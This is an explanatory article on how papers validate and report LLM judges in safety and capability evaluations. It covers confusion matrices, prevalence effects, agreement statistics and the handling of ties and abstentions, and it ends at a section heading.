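# How the validation of LLM judges is reported in safety and capability evaluations

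## LLM judges, human labels and the two-by-two table

An LLM judge, also called a grader, autograder or evaluator, is a language model that grades another model's responses. Researchers use LLM judges because running a benchmark on a dozen models produces tens of thousands of responses, too many for people to read at a reasonable cost. Some judges are general-purpose models given a written prompt, and others are models fine-tuned for grading.

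A judge's output usually takes one of three forms: a yes/no verdict on a response to a prompt, such as "safe" or "unsafe"; a preference between two responses to the same request, sometimes with the option of a tie; or a score that places a single response on a scale. The same model can produce all three. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) prompted ten language models in four ways: for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", for a yes or no on whether the response was good, and for a comparison with a fixed rival response. They then ranked chatbots by the results. The choice of prompt affected the quality of the ranking nearly as much as the choice of model, so evidence about a judge applies to the model together with its prompt and output format.

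### One evaluation from start to finish

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) measures how often language models help with research misconduct. It uses 270 scenarios, such as a researcher who wants to fill in results from a training run that stopped early. Each scenario has five wordings, four that ask for misconduct with varying openness and one that is benign. Sixteen models answered all 1,350 prompts, and two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the 21,600 responses. The judges labelled each response to a misconduct request "compliance" or "refusal", counting any useful help as compliance.

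Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with their consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.857 (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher, at 0.868, but completed fewer of its gradings, so GPT-5.5 became the main judge. The abstract summarises this work in one sentence that mentions human validation and gives the kappa. It then gives the headline result that models fail to refuse in 71.7% of cases under the most covert wording.

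That 71.7% comes from GPT-5.5's verdicts. Humans read fewer than one in twenty of the benchmark's responses, to evaluate the judge. The test set is the set of responses used to calculate a headline figure, and usually only the judge grades them. The validation set is the set of responses that have both a human label and a judge verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call it a calibration set in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

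The reference label is the human label that researchers treat as correct when they measure the judge. The term comes from medical testing, where *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* reports that researchers increasingly write "reference standard" instead of "gold standard" because the standard itself may be wrong. The human labels used to measure LLM judges may also be wrong. In SciIntBench, the three annotators agreed with one another at kappas between 0.852 and 0.894, about as closely as the judges agreed with the annotators' consensus.

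### Counting the judge's errors

Every harmful-response rate in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on safety training, comes from one judge, GPT-4o-mini. To check it, two annotators labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settled on 112 unsafe and 88 safe. The judge had passed 13 of the unsafe responses and flagged 1 of the safe ones. Those numbers fix every cell of a small table:

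| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: unsafe** | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| **Reference label: safe** | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A table that crosses reference labels with judge verdicts is a confusion matrix. By convention one outcome is "positive", and in what follows it is the failure that the evaluation counts, here an unsafe response. (Lee and colleagues count correct answers as positive, so their sensitivity is specificity under this convention, and the reverse.) Six quantities come straight from the counts:

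| Quantity | Definition | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | share of responses on which verdict and reference label match | (99 + 87) / 200 | 93% |
| Sensitivity | share of true failures that the judge flags | 99 / 112 | 88.4% |
| Specificity | share of true non-failures that the judge passes | 87 / 88 | 98.9% |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are true failures | 99 / 100 | 99% |
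| Prevalence | share of all responses that are true failures | 112 / 200 | 56% |
| Judged failure rate | share of all responses that the judge flags | 100 / 200 | 50% |

The judge labels 50% of these responses unsafe, while the annotators labeled 56% unsafe, so it under-reports harm. The agreement rate does not show this. If the two error cells were swapped, so that the judge missed 1 unsafe response and flagged 13 safe ones, agreement would still be 93%, but the judge would label 56% unsafe and the annotators 50%. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that, in general, accuracy (another name for the agreement rate) does not distinguish a judge that misses positives from one that over-predicts them.

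The direction of a judge's errors matters because one kind is often more common than the other. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Across all of them, accepting a failed task was three times as common as rejecting a successful one.

The researchers chose 100 responses that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, so the judged failure rate of 50% is a result of their sampling. The sensitivity also depends partly on this sampling. In a test set where the judge flags far fewer than half of the responses, the failures it missed make up a larger share of all failures, so sensitivity is lower.

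### What changes with prevalence

Sensitivity uses only the row of true failures, and specificity uses only the row of true non-failures. Adding responses of one kind therefore leaves both unchanged, provided the judge's error rate on the new responses is the same as on the old ones of that kind. Precision, the agreement rate and the judged failure rate all use both rows, so they change with prevalence.

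*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, works through a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in two populations of 1,000 people. The same arithmetic applies to a judge and 1,000 responses:

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Failures missed | 50 | 5 |
| Non-failures flagged | 100 | 190 |
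| Non-failures passed | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 82% | 19% |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 80.5% |
| Judged failure rate | 55% | 23.5% |

The judge is the same in every column, but in the right-hand column, where failures are rare, four in five flags are false alarms and the judged failure rate is nearly five times the true rate. Safety evaluations of well-behaved models are closer to this case.

The agreement rate equals prevalence times sensitivity plus (1 − prevalence) times specificity. When failures are rare, it is close to specificity, so a judge can have a high agreement rate while missing most of the failures. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items, 10 of them positive. A judge that finds 5 of the 10 and raises no false alarms agrees with the labels on 95% of items, and a judge that never flags anything agrees on 90%.

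In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked three LLMs to check 348 sentence pairs from an English grammar benchmark by choosing the more natural sentence in each. About 5.5% of the pairs were bad, meaning that most human raters did not prefer the sentence the benchmark marks as acceptable. The LLMs matched the human majority on 94 to 95% of all pairs but caught only 9 to 20% of the bad ones. A single human rater caught 47% of the bad pairs but matched the majority on only 87% of all pairs, so choosing a checker by agreement rate would have favored the LLMs, which were worse at detecting bad pairs.

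Medical sources disagree about how stable sensitivity and specificity are across populations. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. This is partly because some cases are easier to detect than others, and the mix of cases differs between populations. The problem seems at least as serious for LLM judges. Blatant compliance with a harmful request is probably easier to spot than veiled compliance, so a sensitivity measured mostly on blatant cases would overstate how well the judge detects compliance in a test set made up mostly of veiled cases.

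### Estimating a rate and ranking systems

Researchers can use an LLM-judged evaluation to estimate how often a system fails or to rank several systems. A judge may be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

If system A fails on 5% of prompts and system B on 10%, the judge from the example above, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, will flag 23.5% of A's responses and 27% of B's. Both figures are far too high, but their order is right. Apart from sampling noise, any judge will rank systems correctly if it flags failures more often than non-failures and has the same error rates on every system.

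Suppose the judge suits B's style and passes 95% of B's good responses instead of 80%. B's judged failure rate drops to 13.5%, which wrongly places B ahead of A even though the judge is now more accurate overall. Researchers therefore need evidence that errors fall evenly across systems to support a ranking, and evidence of how large the errors are in each direction to support an estimated rate.

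Gera and colleagues argue that benchmarks for judges count errors on single responses but ignore how those errors are distributed across systems. They ranked 63 systems with 48 judges and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. Judges that were better at grading single responses were not always better at ranking systems.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges re-decide 4,000 comparisons between nine chatbots that users had already voted on. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Those last two nearly reproduced the human ranking even though they agreed only weakly with individual votes, at kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. Individual votes are noisy,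 but much of the noise averages out over many comparisons.

Tang and Qu's paper shows the opposite case, in which the ranking is sound but the levels are not. They removed every sentence pair that an LLM checker had flagged and rescored ten language models on the rest. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average, but at most 2 of the 45 possible pairs of models changed order. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar result for scores. Its judge ordered responses by harmfulness about as well as a human annotator did, but placed them at a different level on the scale. The researchers therefore use the judge to track changes during training, not to measure absolute amounts of harm. A constant offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but it remains in a failure rate reported on its own.

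### Repeatability and validity

Evaluators sometimes justify using a judge by showing that it gives the same verdict when it grades the same item again, which is called repeatability or test-retest reliability. Validity is agreement with the right answer, and the reference label serves as a proxy for that answer. Random variation in a judge's verdicts limits its validity, but a perfectly repeatable judge can still make the same errors every time.

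Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always preferred the first response would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would carry no information about quality. They found milder forms of this bias in working judges. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons with human ratings, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. But when every pair was shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers, its kappa was the third lowest of 21 judges. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated comparison, but its kappa with the human votes was 0.30.

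Agreement between different judges is open to the same objection, since models can share a bias. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people score legal reasoning about human rights cases. The judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, but the best judge's correlation with the human ranking was only 0.33. SciIntBench also reports 96.3% agreement between its two judges over about 20,500 responses, but only the comparison with the 1,000 human-labelled responses is direct evidence of whether the verdicts are right.

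A direct comparison with human labels may not show whether a reported failure rate is too high or too low, or by how much. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations that include images, checked its judge on 300 randomly sampled interactions. The judge's safety verdict matched the human one on 269 of them, or 89.7%, but the paper's table of results doesn't break down the other 31. If all 31 were unsafe interactions that the judge passed, the judged failure rate in the sample is 10.3 percentage points too low. If all were safe interactions that it flagged, the rate is 10.3 points too high. If the two kinds of error were about equally common, the rate is nearly right.

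## What judge papers report

Many papers, like DailySafe, support an LLM judge with a single rate of agreement with people. The best-known precedent is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with those of human voters. Its abstract reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". Later papers cite the study as evidence that LLM judges work, and many repeat its comparison between a judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another.

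### The MT-Bench study

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they class as experts. Each person compared answers from two unnamed models side by side and voted for one or for a tie. Everyone judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes.

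GPT-4 judged every pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. The researchers counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among humans, the two raters are different people. These are the results for the first turn of the conversations:

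| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and the human majority | 67% | 85% |
| One person and the human majority | 81% | 90% |
| Two raters voting at random | 33% | 50% |

The "over 80%" figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes every comparison that either rater called a tie, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, and people agreed with each other 67% and 82% of the time. So the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other holds either way, but agreement exceeds 80% only without ties.

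Agreement between two people is also a low standard for a judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. No judge can do better than to vote with the majority every time, so they treat the agreement between individuals and the majority as an upper bound. GPT-4 matched a typical individual but fell short of that bound by 5 points without ties and 15 points with them.

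Agreement also varied widely with the gap between the two models being compared. GPT-4 and the human voters agreed on about 70% of the votes that weren't ties when the models had similar win rates, and on nearly all of them when one model was far stronger. An average over six models of very different ability is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would separate two models of similar quality, which is what people usually want from a leaderboard.

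The researchers repeated the comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Here they tested three judges:

| Judge | Agreement with visitors, with ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% |

The three judges look almost equally good when ties are excluded, but GPT-4 leads by about ten points when ties are included, mainly because the other two more often failed to pick a consistent winner.

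Zheng and colleagues write that their study "largely neglects safety". They expected that changing the prompt would adapt the method to harmlessness and honesty, but didn't test this. A safety evaluation that cites their figure relies on a result about which of two chat answers people prefer. Their main result also has no false-negative rate, because a preference between two answers has no "failure" class.

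In a small side experiment, GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt, the number fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a judge with 85% agreement on preferences can miss most of the wrong answers on one kind of question.

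### Human agreement as a pass mark

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison with human agreement into a formal test. The NVIDIA researchers assembled 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Three trained annotators, and then 54 language models, compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0.

A model has to pass two steps. The first requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 between its scores and the average human score. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so a judge that always scores 0.3 too low can still reach the maximum of 1. The second step uses Cohen's kappa to address this weakness. It averages the model's kappa with each of the three annotators and compares the result with the annotators' kappas with one another, which average 0.801. It reports the difference as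 a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the model and the human mean.

Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. Han and colleagues call 23 of these 27 "human-like" because their z-scores lie within one standard deviation of the human mean. They call the other four, which scored higher, "super-consistent", and leave open whether these four are more reliable than individual people or miss subtleties that make people disagree. The A, A, B example suggests a plainer explanation, which is that any judge that usually gives the majority's answer will agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another.

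The pass mark depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. It also depends on the choice of cut-off. The researchers use one standard deviation, but they calculate that 18 models would pass at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96. And because they recalculate the human benchmark for each model, a model can fail with a higher kappa than one that passes. Qwen2.5-32B passes with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B fails with 0.754.

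A larger problem is that the standard depends on how closely the annotators agree with each other. Those in this study had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot phase before they could start, and they agreed closely. Less careful annotators would have agreed less, so a worse judge could have matched them. The results also give only each model's correlation, kappa and z-score, which, like an agreement rate, don't show the direction of its errors.

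### Which statistics papers choose

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers that introduce or study LLM judges and evaluators, including the MT-Bench paper. For each they recorded the form of the judge's output and the statistics that the researchers reported. Grouped by the category that the audit assigns to each paper, the pattern is as follows:

| Category | Papers | Usual statistics |
|---|---|---|
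| Graded scores | 11 | Correlations with human scores, often two or three coefficients together |
| Preference between two responses | 7 | Agreement rate, accuracy, F1 or win rate |
| Yes/no verdicts | 3 | No common practice |
| Panels of several judges | 2 | Depends on the task |
| Several kinds of label | 1 | Cohen's kappa for categories, rank correlation for scores |

(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.)

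The choice of statistic mostly depends on the form of the output. The last row is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch cite it as a good example because it uses a suitable statistic for each kind of label.

The three papers that use yes/no judgments report different things about their judges. CheckEval has a judge answer a checklist of yes/no questions, adds up the answers, and reports how well the totals correlate with human ratings. That correlation doesn't show how often the individual answers are wrong. ARES, which evaluates answers that draw on retrieved documents, treats its judges as classifiers and uses a small set of human labels to put confidence intervals around the results. RAGAS does a similar job, and its prompts let the judge answer that it has insufficient information, but it doesn't separately report how often this happens.

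Judges produce ties, refusals, malformed outputs and verdicts of "cannot assess", and researchers must decide how to handle them before calculating any statistic. Rao and Callison-Burch found that some papers drop these cases and others count them as one of the valid labels. Two agreement rates of 85% may therefore not measure the same thing. Almost none of the papers presents its handling of these cases as a deliberate choice.

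The audit covers only 24 papers, 14 of them from 2023, and by its own account isn't a comprehensive survey. Most of the papers propose or test a method of evaluation. Researchers who want others to adopt a judge have a strong reason to validate it, perhaps stronger than researchers who only need one to score a benchmark. Only three of the papers fall in the yes/no category, the form that benchmarks such as SciIntBench use to count harmful responses.

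### How many papers check their judge

A much larger study covers papers that merely use a judge. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 (NLG is natural language generation). Three language models read the full text of each paper and answered questions about it, such as whether it used an LLM judge and whether it used human evaluation. The researchers combined the answers by majority vote and had a fourth model check them. They excluded classification, code generation and other work with outputs that a program can verify, which left 3,334 papers, mostly on dialogue, translation, summarisation and question answering.

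Fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023. By 2025 the share was 46%, and it had overtaken human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. In all, 679 papers used a judge, and they divide as follows:

| Papers that used an LLM judge | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No human evaluation | 246 | 36% |
| Human evaluation, but no explicit comparison with the judge | 179 | 26% |
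| Explicit comparison of judge and humans | 254 | 37% |

The abstract gives a lower figure, that fewer than 8% of papers validate a judge against people, but this is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which did not use a judge. The reported figure of 16% for 2025 is also a share of all papers. Since 46% of that year's papers used a judge, about 35% of those validated it against people.

The middle row of the table is the most surprising, because these papers already included both human evaluation and a judge. In 76% of them, the people and the judge rated at least one quality in common, such as fluency, so most could have compared the two with little extra work. Judge use doesn't seem to displace human evaluation. After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without a judge.

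How far can one trust a count that language models produced? Yang and colleagues had nine researchers check the model's answers on 90 papers that used both a judge and human evaluation. They report 88.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.67 on whether a paper compares the two. They also mention that the model found a comparison in 72 of the 90 papers and the people found one in 70. Those totals are enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix:

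| | Model: comparison | Model: no comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: comparison** | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| **People: no comparison** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The model was wrong on 6 of the 72 papers it classified as containing a comparison and on 4 of the 18 it classified as containing none. If the same error rates hold for all 433 papers with both kinds of evaluation, about 273 contain a comparison, which raises the share among papers that used a judge from 37% to 40%. This correction is rough because one group has only 18 papers and the two people who read each paper agreed only 75.6% of the time.

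The total of 679 may be too high as well. In a separate check on 110 papers, about one in six of those that the models marked as using a judge did not use one. If that error rate applied to all 679, the share with a comparison would rise to nearly half. So the published 37% is probably too low, but most papers in this literature that use a judge still seem to lack an explicit validation.

Papers that compare a judge with people sometimes find weak agreement. Researchers collected results by hand from 70 such papers and found that correlations between judges and people were moderately high for overall quality, but the median was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and for coherence. Validating a judge on overall quality therefore doesn't show that it can score fluency.

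### Two reviews of healthcare studies

Medicine is a useful test of validation practice, because mistakes matter and qualified experts exist. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, searched six databases for work published between January 2020 and January 2026. They screened 11,727 records, followed up citations and ended with 49 studies. They then counted the human experts who took part in validating each judge:

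| Experts | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

Among the 36 studies with any experts, the median number of experts was three. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, had the largest panel, with 262 physicians.

Experts were involved in 36 of the 49 studies, but they did not always validate the judge. In some studies they wrote or labelled the reference material, and in others they rated the same outputs as the judge. In a third group they only looked over a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards, without comparing them item by item. So at most 36 of the 49 studies measured the judge against experts, and the number could be much lower.

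Li, Akhtar and colleagues also report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for benchmark tasks and 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning. This ordering is plausible, since judges should do better on well-defined tasks, but the gaps between tasks may partly reflect the choice of statistic. The ranges combine different statistics, such as intraclass correlations (a measure of consistency between raters' scores) and F1 scores.

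MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks, illustrates the problem with using human agreement as a pass mark. Its panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The panel meets the MT-Bench abstract's standard for human-level performance because the clinicians disagree a great deal, and a failure rate computed from either set of ratings would be unreliable.

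A different team reviewed a larger set of studies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases for work from January 2023 to February 2026 and included 134 studies. They summarised the results for three common statistics:

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
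| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Each row covers less than a tenth of the 134 studies. Researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish the figure, or to use the judge at all, so the medians are probably better than an untested judge would achieve.

Studies in the review show how much a reported figure depends on the researchers' choices. In one, the judge's agreement rate was 0.83 when it only had to match at least one expert, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. In another, an agreement rate of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. In a third study, Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts. The model's kappa with the human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on versions that the researchers had altered. The second value is far below the range in the table, which evidently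 uses one selected figure per study.

The sample is also likely to under-represent evaluations that use the judge as a routine tool, where thin validation seems most likely. Li, Li and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge" and "GPT as judge". That search could easily miss a study that calls its judge a grader or an autograder, or mentions it only in the methods section.

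### Whether anyone has counted confusion matrices

None of these four surveys reports, in its main results, how many papers publish a confusion matrix. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing one, but their audit has no column for it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues assessed validation by the number of experts, the tests for bias and how close each system was to deployment.

Yang and colleagues had a model extract the method of comparison, the statistic and its value from papers. Their software lost most tables when it converted the papers from PDF to text. People who read the same papers found about 14 results per paper, while the model found about four. Confusion matrices are normally presented as tables, so this method would have missed many of them even if the researchers had asked the model to extract them.

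Li, Li and colleagues come closest to showing how often studies report errors separately for each true class. Their list of statistics used in healthcare studies includes sensitivity, specificity and a clinician-confirmed false-negative rate, so at least a few researchers report errors this way. They don't say how many studies do this. Their summary of results uses agreement, kappa and correlation because many studies report them, which suggests that class-conditional error rates are less common.

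## How ties, abstentions and averaging change an agreement figure

The same set of verdicts can produce very different agreement figures, depending on how researchers treat ties, abstentions and invalid outputs. If the judge checks several criteria for each response, the figure also depends on how researchers average the results.

### Three treatments of "cannot assess"

Many judges grade responses against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a response either meets or does not. The prompt may also allow a third verdict, "cannot assess", for responses that contain too little information. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an invented example with 100 verdicts on one criterion:

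| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| **Human: unmet** | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Human: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

They compare three common treatments of the abstentions:

| Treatment | Responses counted | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop abstentions | 70 | 0.714 | 0.42 |
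| Recode abstentions as "unmet" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.39 |
| Keep three classes | 100 | 0.600 | 0.37 |

Dropping abstentions removes every response on which either the human or the judge abstained, so the resulting figure measures how often the two agree when both give a verdict. It holds for all responses only if abstention is unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely because the option exists for responses that are hard to assess. Dropping abstentions also hides the judge's error of giving a definite verdict on responses that the human considered impossible to assess. The judge did this on 10 of the 20 such responses.

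With abstentions recoded as "unmet", the agreement figure measures how often the two agree on whether a response demonstrably meets the criterion. This makes sense when a response should count as unmet unless it clearly meets the criterion, for example when a medical answer has to state a dose. It is risky for a criterion such as "contains working instructions for an attack", where "unmet" is the good outcome, because recoding would count an unassessed response as safe. Recoding also gives the same score to a judge that reports uncertainty and one that confidently answers "unmet".

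If "cannot assess" is kept as a third class, the plain agreement rate measures how often the two raters give the same verdict, including on whether the response can be assessed. It counts "cannot assess" against "met" as a full disagreement, the same as "unmet" against "met". In the example, 20 of the 40 disagreements involve an abstention, and giving those half credit would raise the rate from 0.60 to 0.70.

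The choice can affect an evaluation's headline result more than its agreement rate. Suppose that "unmet" is the failure that the evaluation counts, and that the judge gives the three verdicts in the same proportions on the test set. Using the counts above:

| Treatment | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judged failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop abstentions | 20/30 = 67% | 30/40 = 75% | 35/80 = 44% |
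| Recode abstentions as "unmet" | 40/55 = 73% | 30/45 = 67% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Keep three classes | 20/35 = 57% | 30/45 = 67% | 35/100 = 35% |

Dropping abstentions and recoding them as failures give nearly the same agreement rate, but the judged failure rates differ by 11 points. If researchers drop abstentions when they validate the judge but count them as failures on the test set, they have validated a different measurement from the one they report.

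### Coverage and invalid outputs

Coverage is the share of responses on which the judge gives a verdict instead of abstaining. In the example, coverage is 80%, but the agreement rate of 0.714 is calculated from only 70% of the responses because the human abstained on another 10%.

Coverage shows how much abstentions could change the agreement rate. Of the 80 responses on which the human gave a definite verdict, the judge agreed on 50, disagreed on 20 and abstained on 10. If the judge had to answer those 10, its agreement rate on all 80 would be between 62.5% and 75%. More abstentions would widen this range, so Rao and Callison-Burch warn against comparing a kappa of 0.7 from a sample with 40% abstentions to the same kappa from a sample with 5%.

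Invalid outputs from the judge raise a similar problem, though they may reflect a formatting failure rather than uncertainty about the response. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, queries the judge again after an invalid output and records a tie if the second output is also invalid. This is meant to avoid systematic bias, but each tie counts as half a win for both models, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of comparisons were recorded as ties this way, a model that won 80% of the others would score 77%.

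### Averaging over decisions, criteria or responses

A rubric with ten criteria turns 100 responses into 1,000 decisions. Researchers can pool all the decisions and calculate one agreement figure (micro-averaging), calculate a figure for each criterion and take the mean (macro-averaging), or combine the criteria into one verdict per response and measure agreement on those verdicts.

Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria. One comes up in 80% of responses and is easy to judge, with a kappa of 0.9. The other comes up in 5% and is hard, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa near 0.85, because most concern the easy criterion, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. If the rare criterion covers a dangerous failure, such as recommending a lethal dose in a medical answer, a reader who sees only the pooled figure won't know that the judge does little better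 than chance on it.

Agreement on whole responses can differ from agreement on individual criteria, depending on how the rubric combines them. Suppose a response passes only if it meets all ten criteria, and the judge wrongly marks 5% of met criteria as unmet. If those errors are independent, the judge will fail about 40% of the responses that deserve to pass, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. In practice the errors probably cluster, because one misreading can affect several criteria, and the judge would then fail fewer good responses. Because of clustering, 1,000 decisions about 100 responses also carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, so a confidence interval that assumes independence will usually be too narrow.

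### Ties between two responses

Leaving out ties raised GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 66% to 85%. Agreement still rises, from 0.49 to 0.70, after correcting for guessing, which is easier with two options than with three. The correction uses the random baselines that Zheng and colleagues give, 33% with ties and 50% without.

Ties are common in close comparisons, so leaving them out removes many of the hardest cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the tie rate fell as the gap between two models grew, with a correlation of −0.575. Among the most closely matched pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Dropping ties also made close contests look easier to settle. For a pair near the closer end of the range, reliably detecting a difference took 186 votes without ties and 300 when each tie counted as half a vote for both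 sides.

An agreement rate that excludes ties should therefore be reported with the share of votes it covers. GPT-4's 85% agreement rate on the first turn of MT-Bench covers 859 of 1,343 votes, or 64%. On Chatbot Arena, the similar rates for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude cover 63%, 51% and 48% of the votes.

Many judges call far fewer ties than people do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and kept the ties. People had called ties in 24% of the comparisons, while four of the five judges did so in only 3 to 4%. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of single-turn questions. A judge that never calls a tie can agree with at most 76% of the labels in Soumik's sample, however well it picks winners. The fifth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, called ties as often as people did but had the lowest agreement, at 58%, so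 it evidently called many of them on the wrong comparisons.

Researchers also use scoring rules that give ties partial or full credit. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives half a point when the judge calls a tie and people preferred one response, so a judge that always called a tie would score 50%. The paper also uses only the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench items on which all human labels agreed, which probably makes the task easier.

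*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) uses a more generous rule to measure agreement between two LLM judges. On one set of comparisons, the judges gave the same verdict 30.5% of the time, but the rate rose to 86.5% when a tie from either judge counted as agreement. Across the study, one judge called ties in 32% of comparisons and the other in 17%. Two judges that called ties at those rates and otherwise chose winners at random would agree about 72% of the time under the generous rule, so 86.5% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

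Soumik also tested the MT-Bench study's rule of recording a tie when the verdict changes with the order of the responses, and found that its effect depends on whether the labels include ties. The rule raised Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 65% to 68% on MT-Bench, where a quarter of the human labels are ties. It lowered the same model's agreement from 66.5% to 60% on LLMBar, where one response is always clearly better and a tie is therefore always wrong.

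Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish three kinds of tie: those between equivalent answers, those that reflect real uncertainty, and those in which the judge misses a difference that people can see. They built pairs of answers, added citations to the worse one, and told judges with increasing strictness to ignore the citations. The strictest prompts eliminated wins for the worse answer, which had reached 50.5% in one set of pairs, but they also led judges to call ties on pairs where human annotators preferred the better answer. Leaving out the judge's ties would hide these missed differences and show only the improvement.

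### Why exact match and kappa differ on MT-Bench

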